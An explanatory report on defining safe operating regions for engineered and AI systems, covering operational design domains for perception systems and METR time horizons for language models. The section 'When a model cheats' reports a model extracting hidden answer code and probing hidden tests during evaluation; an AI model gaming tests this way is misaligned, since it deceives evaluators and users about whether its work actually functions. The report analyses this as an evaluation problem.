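The engineer can also run the machine at an effort of 7.1, where the model predicts 4.02 and the machine produces about 3.41. If the noise is 0.01, the gap is 61 times the noise, and a single run is enough to reject the region. If the noise is 0.25, one run would be suspicious, and the average of four would be almost five standard errors from the prediction.

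This test works because it takes a measurement where the engineer wants to make a claim. Drug regulators apply the same reasoning when they ask for evidence at production scale. The test doesn't require a list of equations, a prior for the discrepancy or a distance between distributions.

The location of the test matters. At x = 12, the machine produces 4.88, which is 28% below the model's prediction of 6.79. An inspector who records only whether the output exceeds 4 would miss this shortfall, count the test as a pass, and learn nothing about the boundary.

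After a failed test, it is better to treat the failure as evidence against the equation than to fit the same straight line again. If the engineer adds the new measurement to the old ones and refits the line, the slope falls to about 0.546 and the boundary moves only to 7.3, where the machine produces 3.5.

She can even find the boundary without an equation if she is confident that more effort always gives more work. The machine fails at 7.1, so she tries 10 and gets 4.33, then 8.5 and gets 3.88, then 9.25 and gets 4.11. After these four runs, she knows the boundary is between 8.5 and 9.25, and each further run can halve the interval until noise obscures the result. With several operating conditions, the boundary is a surface instead of a point, and mapping it this way takes many more runs. A model then helps her choose where to test.

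Direct tests are impossible when a failure would be a disaster, as in a nuclear power plant. A test also covers only the conditions it is run in. In the cold-hall example, a run at x = 9.1 produces 4.07 at 20 °C and passes, but the same run in the cold produces 3.1.

If the surroundings vary from day to day, the owner can apply Wilks's reasoning to the machine instead of to a simulation. She picks 59 days at random from the working year and runs the machine at the chosen effort on each. If it passes every time, she has 95% confidence that it would pass on at least 95% of that year's working days. This holds whichever equation is right, even if nobody recorded the temperature. If the company moves the machine to a colder hall, those 59 days no longer represent its working conditions, and she has to test again.

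## Image recognition in cars, trains and aircraft: the conditions an AI system is approved for

The maker of a self-driving car has to state on which roads, at what times and in what weather the car may drive itself. Engineers call this set of conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. Standard J3016 from the engineering association SAE, quoted in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can also limit the system to certain places, or require particular features of the road or traffic to be present or absent.

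The idea has spread from cars to aircraft. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the operational design domain (ODD) similarly but applies it to any AI-based system. An ODD lists the relevant conditions, their permitted ranges and how they depend on each other. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility.

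Designers build the system for these conditions, and testers derive their scenarios from them. During use, a monitor can check whether the system is still inside its ODD. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) states that a car that leaves its ODD has to detect this and reach a safe state. Showing that the system is safe inside the ODD is a separate task, and Christensen and colleagues refer to two other standards for it, ISO 21448 and UL 4600.

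An ODD therefore records what the designers intended. Like the official definition of a drug maker's design space, it contains no probability.

Experts usually write the ODD early in development. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) demonstrate this for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, the failure to detect an object, and work backwards through the events that could cause it. The resulting list of conditions includes rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. They divide each condition into classes, such as five grades of fog, the worst with visibility below 60 metres.

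They then refine the boundaries by running simulated drives and fitting a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that sorts conditions into inside and outside the ODD. In one branch, for fast driving in heavy rain, only fog values up to about 2,600 are inside the ODD. If these values are visibilities in metres, as in the list of classes, this rule allows the car to drive in poor visibility but not in good visibility. A few chance results could produce such a rule, and the tree doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

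### A pedestrian detector in fog

Sampling could supply the missing probabilities. Engineers would fit a model of how the failure rate depends on the conditions, draw many sets of parameters from its posterior, and keep the conditions where the failure rate is acceptable in enough of the draws.

In a constructed example, a camera system has to detect pedestrians, and the specification allows it to miss at most 1% of them. The operating condition is the visibility, v, in hundreds of metres. Engineers drive the car through fog of different thickness, record whether the system detects each pedestrian, and fit the model

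log-odds of a miss = a − bv.

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the miss rate. They are 0 when the system misses half of the pedestrians and about −4.6 when it misses 1%. The parameter b describes how fast the miss rate falls as the fog clears. After the test drives, a and b have independent normal posteriors, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 for a, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.15 for b.

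At a visibility of 500 metres, a draw with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 gives log-odds of −3.9, or a miss rate of 2.0%, which exceeds the limit. A draw with a = −0.3 and b = 1.1 gives log-odds of −5.8, or a miss rate of 0.3%, which meets it. We can calculate the feasibility probability exactly for this model because the log-odds at v are normally distributed with mean −v and variance 0.25 + 0.0225v².

| Visibility | Miss rate at the best estimates | Feasibility probability |
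|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 4.7% | 0.01 |
| 460 m | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 500 m | 0.67% | 0.67 |
| 600 m | 0.25% | 0.91 |
| 640 m | 0.17% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 0.9997 |

With the best estimates, the car may drive itself at any visibility above about 460 metres. For a reliability level of 0.95, the visibility has to be at least about 640 metres.

As in a tolerance interval, the 1% is the allowed failure rate, and the 95% is the engineers' confidence that the real rate is no higher.

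In practice, a and b would probably be correlated, as the two parameters were in the tablet study. With a correlation of 0.5, the region would start at about 585 metres instead of 640.

At 640 metres, the best estimate is one miss in about 600 pedestrians, so measuring the rate there directly would take very many encounters. Most of the information comes from thicker fog, where misses are common, and the engineers rely on the equation's straight line to extend it to clearer air. If the real relationship is curved, the boundary will be wrong in the same way as the simple machine's.

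### Glare

Suppose the engineers did all their test drives under cloud, but a low sun shining into the camera makes the system miss 2% of pedestrians at every visibility. That is twice the limit, so in glare the system violates the specification everywhere in the certified region, even at 1,000 metres, where the calculated feasibility probability is 0.9997.

More drives under cloud would make the engineers more confident but, as with the cold hall, would not reveal the missing variable. Four times as many drives would roughly halve both standard deviations and extend the region down to about 540 metres.

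If someone thinks to test for glare, a fairly small test is enough to find the problem. A system that detects 299 out of 299 pedestrians in glare has a miss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. A system that misses 2% would pass this test only about once in 400 attempts.

The engineers also have to record which drives had glare. If they pool the results and one pedestrian in ten appears in glare, the overall miss rate at 640 metres is only about 0.35%, so the system passes even though it is unfit for use whenever the sun is low.

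### Why an average cannot replace a map

A system's overall accuracy also depends on which cases the testers choose. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that sorts photos of dogs and cats. It recognises 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a random sample of German pets would be 90.7%.

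Both testers measured correctly, but a German customer cannot know what to expect from either result. Wiesbrock concludes that a test set has to contain each kind of situation in proportion to how often it occurs in the ODD. Combinatorial testing, which engineers use to cover many combinations of conditions with few tests, does not take these frequencies into account.

He therefore adds a probability distribution to the list of conditions. His main example is a driverless train, whose ODD includes the curves of the track, the signals, the weather, and the people and vehicles nearby. Engineers specify how often each value occurs and how the values depend on each other, since skiers are unlikely in a hot, dry region. An algorithm combines this information into one distribution, and the testers draw test cases from it.

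If a company already has test results from the wrong mix, it can reweight them. Both testers of the pet program would get 90.7% if they gave cats a weight of 4/7 and dogs a weight of 3/7. But reweighting needs at least some results for every kind of situation, so it can't account for glare if no test drive had any.

Wiesbrock also derives how many test cases are necessary. Suppose the allowed failure rate is p₀ and the real rate is p, and the testers accept a 5% risk of wrongly failing a good system and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad one. The required number of cases is then about

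1.645² × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

Testing takes about 3,130 cases if the allowed error rate is 1% and the real rate is 0.5%. It takes more than 31 million cases for a train that has to detect 99.9999% of people on the tracks, if the real miss rate is again half the allowed one.

A representative average is useful to an operator whose conditions match the assumed mix, but it doesn't show which conditions to permit. Suppose the pedestrian detector works in a place where visibility is 1,000 metres for 90% of pedestrians and 300 metres for the other 10%. Its average miss rate is about 0.5%, which is within the limit, although it misses almost one pedestrian in 20 in the fog. On a coast where 40% of pedestrians appear in such fog, the same detector would have an average miss rate of 1.9%.

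Wiesbrock describes a similar problem with skin colour. A hypothetical system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the system misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. He therefore requires the system to meet the limit for each group separately, using a representative sample of each.

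The same reasoning applies to fog and glare. An operator who knows the miss rate for each combination of visibility and glare can calculate the average for any mix of conditions, but the average alone isn't enough to work out the individual rates. Measuring each rate separately requires many cases. Ten bands of visibility, each with and without glare, make 20 combinations, which need about 63,000 cases at 3,130 each. A model that connects the bands can reduce this number by using results at one visibility to help estimate the miss rate at the next.

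### Searching for the boundary in a simulator

Simulated tests cost much less than real ones, and a computer can choose each test based on the results so far. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* to find how good an aircraft's camera system has to be to avoid collisions.

Three properties of the detection system vary across the simulations: how far away it can detect another aircraft, how reliably it detects one at close range, and how wide its field of view is. The simulator generates random encounters with another aircraft and records whether the two come dangerously close. A combination of properties counts as safe if this happens in fewer than 30% of encounters, a limit chosen only for demonstration. The method accepts a combination when the probability that it is safe, given the simulated encounters,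 exceeds 0.95.

Their method works as follows.

1. Treat every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each combination at the start.
2. Run one encounter and update the distribution for that combination with Bayes' theorem.
3. Share the result with similar combinations at a reduced weight, so that ten passes at one of them count as fewer than ten at its neighbour.
4. Choose the next combination from those not yet accepted, favouring ones that are probably safe or have had few tests.
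5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then keep every combination that meets the 0.95 requirement.

Sharing results between combinations considerably reduces the number of runs needed. If the limit were 10%, a combination tested on its own would need 28 passes in a row before the method accepted it. But too much sharing is dangerous near the boundary, where safe and unsafe combinations are close together. Katz and colleagues therefore estimate from the data how far to share each result, and share less where the failure rate changes quickly.

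The first test of the method used a simulated pendulum that a controller keeps upright using camera images. The map had 441 combinations of two measurement errors, and the limit on the failure rate was 10%. A reliable reference came from running 10,000 simulations for every combination, or 4.4 million in total. A version of the method with a fixed amount of sharing found most of the safe combinations after 500 simulations. After 2,000, it had wrongly accepted two combinations.

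The aircraft map had 3,528 combinations, so the reference took 35 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues ran each competing method five times. Their method needed the fewest encounters to find the safe region, and at least 95% of the combinations it accepted were safe. A Gaussian process with 100 encounters per tested combination missed many safe combinations near the boundary. With 5,000, it found more of them but needed far more simulation.

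As in the reactor studies, the confidence level accounts only for the limited number of simulations, not for what the simulator leaves out. The result is also a list of requirements for the camera, not an ODD. If the camera has to detect aircraft 2,000 metres away, someone still has to find out in what weather it can do so.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) directly maps the operating conditions of a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. The two conditions are the angle of descent, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator produces an image for each pair of values, and the network fails if it doesn't detect the runway.

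A Gaussian process model fitted to the results predicts where the network fails. In each round, the computer tests three more conditions: one where the prediction is very uncertain, one near the predicted boundary of the failure region, and one where the model predicts a failure. At first it mostly tests conditions that are common in real flights, such as a descent of about 3 degrees, and later it explores the rest.

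Moss and colleagues then weight the map by how often each condition occurs to get the overall probability of failure. According to their paper, the method was being used to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for the machine-learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

The map would need a stricter boundary to serve as an official limit. When the same input always gives the same result, the method counts a condition as a failure only if the predicted probability of failure is at least one half. The boundary is therefore a best estimate, like the boundary of the nominal region. The map also has only two axes, so it leaves out rain and low sun.

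### Building an ODD from recorded data

A company may have years of records of where its system has operated but no written ODD. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose constructing one from such records. They start with conditions that already count as inside the ODD and measure how closely any other condition resembles them.

Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point, after the computer has removed near-duplicates. The computer places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each anchor. Its value Aᵢ(d) is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The kernels combine into one score, the affinity:

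A(d) = 1 − (1 − A₁(d)) × (1 − A₂(d)) × … × (1 − A_N(d)).

For example, if one anchor contributes 0.6 and another 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition near several anchors therefore scores higher than a condition near only one.

The kernels have to be wide enough to fill the gaps between anchors but not much wider. Christensen and colleagues set the maximum width to the typical distance between neighbouring anchors, multiplied by √(ln N), where N is the number of anchors. For 600,000 anchors, the maximum is about 3.6 times the typical distance. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels, so a single unusual record does not bring a large area into the ODD.

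If the company also has examples of conditions outside the ODD, the computer shrinks the kernels around them until all these examples have a low affinity. It then sets the membership threshold using records it held back at the start. With a budget of 10%, a new record from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal ones. They already knew the true ODD for both. They generated a million test conditions, half spread evenly over slightly more than the permitted ranges and half close to the anchors.

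| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Affinity threshold for a 10% budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Test conditions inside the true ODD | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted conditions inside the true ODD | over 99% | over 99% |
| Conditions in the true ODD that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The method rarely accepted a condition outside the true ODD, but it rejected about half of the conditions inside it. This is far more than the 10% limit, which applies only when conditions occur as often as they do in the records. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the true ODD, and many of the test conditions were in those parts.

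Another test removed a block of conditions from the vertical ODD. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the anchors, wrongly accepted 55% of the points in the block. The kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when it was given examples of excluded conditions.

Results were less stable with sparse data. In an artificial example with five conditions, the region at a fixed threshold overlapped the true ODD by at most 3% with the standard kernel width and by up to 59% with a narrower one. Overlap is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. Calibrating the threshold controls how many valid records the method excludes but does not guarantee that the region has the right shape.

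#### Familiar conditions and safe conditions

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their region shows where the data are dense, which is not necessarily where the system is safe. The ODD will include any unsafe conditions that the records contain but don't label as unsafe, and it will leave out safe conditions that are missing from the records.

For example, suppose the engineers build the pedestrian detector's ODD from all their test drives, which covered visibilities from 200 to 1,500 metres. The kernel method would accept a visibility of 400 metres because the car has often driven in it. But at the best estimates the detector misses 1.8% of pedestrians there, and the map of feasibility probabilities correctly excludes it.

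The kernel method handles glare better than the log-odds model if the records include the angle of the sun. It would reject a low sun ahead of the car because no test drive took place in those conditions. The log-odds model would accept these conditions because it has no term for the sun. An engineer could use both methods and permit only conditions that resemble those of the test drives and in which the system meets the specification with the required confidence. If nobody recorded the angle of the sun, neither method would detect the problem.

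### Which conditions belong on the list

Engineers have to choose the axes before either method can produce a map. Working backwards from hazards helps, and the list for the self-parking car included the angle of the sun. But engineers can only include causes they think of, and a longer list makes the map take more work to produce.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that an ODD describes conditions in fairly general words, whereas the neural network's input consists of pixels or laser measurements. Two scenes can have the same visibility, sun angle and speed but differ in a detail that affects the network's output, such as dirt on the lens. The paper also warns that the collected data may differ systematically from the conditions they are supposed to represent.

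Where a vehicle is safe also depends on how other people drive. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2021) uses a limited set of driving data to estimate where a vehicle is almost always safe, with at least 99.9% confidence. It describes this region as the joint result of the vehicle's own driving, the other road users and the test environment. A car with the same software may therefore need a new estimate in a city where people drive differently.

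Testing on randomly chosen days, as the owner of the simple machine did, includes conditions that nobody thought to list, but only as often as they occur in real life. If glare affects one drive in a hundred, there is a 55% chance that none of 59 randomly chosen drives will include it. Random tests can therefore put an upper limit on the overall failure rate without revealing a rare condition in which the system often fails.

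#### AI systems with many uses

The list of approved conditions is much harder to draw up for AI systems that can write, answer questions and carry out tasks. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that these systems need an ODD too, because without one they have too many possible uses, and therefore too many risks, for evaluators to realistically assess their safety. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

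Khlaaf's proposed ODD has five categories: the field of use, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at risk. A developer would assess the risks of each intended use separately. This is a sensible way to organise an assessment, but it does not provide the probabilities needed for a map. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future research.

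Mapping where a system is safe also takes more tests when the conditions are categories rather than numbers. Engineers can use a detector's results at 500 and 700 metres to help estimate its performance at 600 metres, but there is no value halfway between law and medicine. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of use and 19 protected characteristics as a starting point, which makes 323 pairs. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% would take 299 tests without a failure for each pair, or almost 97,000 in total. These tests would still leave out the other three categories and all the differences within each field.

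In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents, which are language models that act through software tools or robots. They define the ODD as a certified subset of all the situations the agent could encounter. This ODD covers physical surroundings, sensor quality and circumstances such as the time of day, which are already common in ODDs for vehicles. It also covers rules about who may authorise what, and social norms such as privacy.

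In one example, a care robot has to visit three rooms and bring water to patients who need it. Before the robot acts, a separate layer of software compares the estimated situation with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the robot is approved for. One room is closed because of a medical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to another room is poorly lit but still within the ODD, so the robot may continue at a limited speed.

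This check depends on someone having certified the right situations in advance. Bensalem and colleagues assume that certification is complete and require a yes-or-no decision for each situation, with the uncertainty handled earlier. They list changes in the surroundings after certification as an open problem. For example, a care home that changes its rules or furniture may no longer match any certified situation, even if no sensor detects a fault.

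The original definition of an ODD also doesn't specify how well the system has to work, which matters for such agents. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* therefore pairs each set of circumstances with a level of performance. In its example, a radio link has to deliver a certain number of data packets per second at a given level of interference. The pedestrian detector's region also depends on the required performance. If the specification allowed a miss rate of 2% instead of 1%, the region would start at about 550 metres instead of 640.

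## Language models: how long a task can be before reliability falls

A company that uses a language model has to decide which tasks to give it. One simple rule is to limit task length. For example, the model gets any task that a skilled person could finish in half an hour, and people do the longer ones. The operating condition d is then the time a skilled person would need, the specification is a minimum success rate, and the length limit is the boundary of the region.

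METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a figure that could serve as such a boundary. This figure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it to express the capabilities of AI systems in human terms. METR presents it as a measure of capability, not as a limit for safe use, so treating it as the edge of an operating region is this report's interpretation.

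Time horizons are measured in hours of human work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for four hours.

### Timed tasks and a fitted curve

METR's test suite contains about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To measure the length of a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it with the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people need one hour and four hours, for example, the geometric mean is two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions.

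The model attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The uncertain parameters θ are h and β.

In December 2025, using an older version of the suite, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, rounds the 50% horizon to 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's two estimates imply that β is about 0.585. With that value, the curve predicts a success rate of 71% on tasks that take a person one hour and 28% on tasks that take 24 hours.

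### Asking for more than half

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. To find the boundary for a higher success rate p, we solve the curve for the length:

t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

| Success rate required | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR |
| 80% | 27 min | METR |
| 90% | 6 min 45 s | Constructed extrapolation |
| 95% | 1 min 53 s | Constructed extrapolation |
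| 99% | 7 s | Constructed extrapolation |

Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% shortens the longest permitted task by a factor of 11, and raising it to 99% shortens the task by a further factor of about 240.

The 99% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The four curves in the next constructed comparison all pass through METR's two figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

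| Curve | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|
| Normal | 25 s |
| Logistic | 7 s |
| Weibull | 2 s |
| Cauchy | Far below a billionth of a second |

The Cauchy curve approaches 100% so slowly that in practice no task is short enough for 99% reliability. A model that fails 2% of even trivial tasks can't reach 99% either.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says an accurate one would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

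The logistic curve may be wrong at moderate lengths too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, although outside this range difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. The table suggests that a manager could raise Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 80% to 95% by cutting the limit from 27 minutes to 2, but if Fithian is right, the gain would be much smaller.

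When asked for horizons at higher reliability, METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher levels to follow a similar trend. This helps forecasters more than users, because higher reliability still arrives much later. If every horizon doubles every four months, the pace METR has reported for recent models, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 14 months after the 50% horizon does. Under the logistic extrapolation, the 99% horizon reaches that length almost four years after the 50% horizon.

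### Resampling tasks and attempts

The suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, and a different set of tasks would have produced a different horizon. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes estimating this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data.

1. Draw families at random until there are as many as in the original suite. A family can appear more than once or not at all.
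2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and then attempts within each chosen task.
3. Fit the curve to this new data set and record the horizon.
4. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the horizons form the confidence interval.

METR draws whole task families first because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Drawing tasks independently would make the data seem more informative than they are.

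Each fitted curve can serve as one draw of the parameters, although a bootstrap only approximates a posterior. The feasibility probability for tasks of length d is then the share of curves that predict a success rate of at least 50% at that length. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The nominal region therefore extends to about 12 hours. At a reliability level of 0.975, which means 97.5% confidence that the model achieves the 50% success rate, the region extends only to 5 hours, because 2.5% of the resampled horizons are shorter than that.

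The interval extends much further upwards than downwards because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. No task takes a person longer than 30 hours, so there are few failures to show where the model's abilities end. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who insisted that people should take the words "extremely noisy" literally when METR warns about the measurement. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

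### How much the modelling choices matter

The bootstrap keeps METR's curve and its task lengths fixed. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in several other ways to see how much these choices matter.

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 h |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to about a third shorter |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h |
| Correction for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
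| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 h 20 min |

All of these results are within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. But every change in the table lowers the estimate. For example, if correcting for errors also reduced the lower end of the interval by 36%, the cautious boundary would fall from 5 hours to about 3.

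The private-task result shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR has published about 15% of its suite, including five machine learning research tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised those five. METR suspects the model did well because it is good at this type of work.

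Failures on very easy tasks also affect the boundary for long ones. METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

This happens because the fitting method heavily penalises failures on tasks where the curve predicts success. The penalty for a failure is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted success rate. It is 0.69 when p is 50% and 6.9 when p is 99.9%, so one careless mistake on an easy task can count as much as ten failures on tasks at the horizon. The fit reduces this penalty by making the curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Removing the mistakes makes the curve steeper.

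A gap in the data can have a similar effect in the other direction. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but on none between two and four hours. METR's curve put the model's horizon at 59 minutes, but near that length the curve was well below the observed success rates.

### When a model cheats

The scoring rule can matter more than the sampling error. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

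| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard the attempt | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as success | Over 270 h | Not stated |

The first interval spans a factor of 8, while the estimates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of at least 24. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have helped to locate the boundary, so it was not a neutral compromise.

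When defining an operating region, it makes the most sense to count cheating as failure, as METR's standard rule does, because a customer who asks for working software doesn't want a program that only fools the tests. The result still depends on catching the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often the model cheats. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

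### The length itself is uncertain

The length of a task is harder to measure than the temperature of a reactor, because people work at different speeds and a manager has to estimate the length before anyone has done the work.

METR compared how long different people took on the same tasks and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Where it had both an estimate and a measured time, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. If a manager estimates that a task will take 27 minutes but it really takes 108, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 predicts a success rate of 64% instead of 80%.

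These errors also bias the horizon. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, so a model that solves half of them seems more capable than it is.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's average includes only people who succeeded, so it leaves out those who might have finished with more time. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

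The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all tasks really take twice as long as recorded, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. Someone forecasting progress can ignore such an error, but a limit based on the horizon would be wrong by a factor of two.

### Tasks of the same length

If every minute of human work carried the same small risk of a fatal mistake, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for the model. It fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, so its average success rate falls more gradually with task length.

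METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded on every attempt for about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user told that the success rate is about 50% might run the model again after a failure, but this would almost never help with the third of tasks that it failed every time.

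OpenAI found a similar spread in its own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Their success rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Tasks of different kinds may also differ in length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the kind of work.

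A constructed example shows what a second operating condition would add. Suppose someone rates the vagueness of each task's instructions, m, from 0 for perfectly clear to 4 for very vague. The log-odds of success are

2.5 − 0.6 × ln(t/10) − 0.8m,

where t is the length in minutes. For a success rate of 80%, the longest permitted task is 64 minutes if m = 0, 17 minutes if m = 1 and 4 minutes if m = 2.

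Suppose the test suite contains equal numbers of tasks with m = 0 and m = 2 at every length, and nobody has recorded the vagueness. The average success rate falls to 80% at about 12 minutes. At that length the model succeeds on 92% of the clear tasks but only 69% of the vague ones. The 12-minute boundary is therefore too strict for clear tasks and too generous for vague ones, and a company with mostly vague tasks will have a lower success rate than the average.

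Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to 18 demands, including reasoning and various kinds of knowledge, in *General scales unlock AI evaluation*. They wrote a rubric for each demand and used a language model to rate test questions on all 18. They then trained a statistical model to predict from these ratings whether a given language model would answer a question correctly.

They tested 15 language models on 63 tasks. Their predictions were better than those made directly from the question's text, especially for tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data. This matters for an operating region because companies rarely use a model on exactly the tasks in a benchmark. Questions about different subjects can make similar demands on a model, so those demands can be used to connect categories such as law and medicine, which have no natural order.

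Even when individual answers are predicted well, the predicted probabilities also have to be accurate near the required success rate to define a region. If a model succeeds on only 70% of the tasks for which the prediction is 95%, a region based on those predictions will include many unsuitable tasks. Someone also has to rate each new task before using the map, and errors in the ratings put the task in the wrong place, as errors in its estimated length do.

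### Benchmarks and real work

Many critics doubt that results from METR's suite apply to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks have limited resources, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Each difference makes a task easier than its length alone suggests.

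*The latest AI scaling graph* rejects human time as a measure of difficulty, although it praises the care that went into the tasks. METR itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model. An imperfect measure can still define a useful region if success reliably falls as the measure rises, but the boundary applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite.

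Using results AI companies have published from their own work, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that models reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's results and a general capability index give horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

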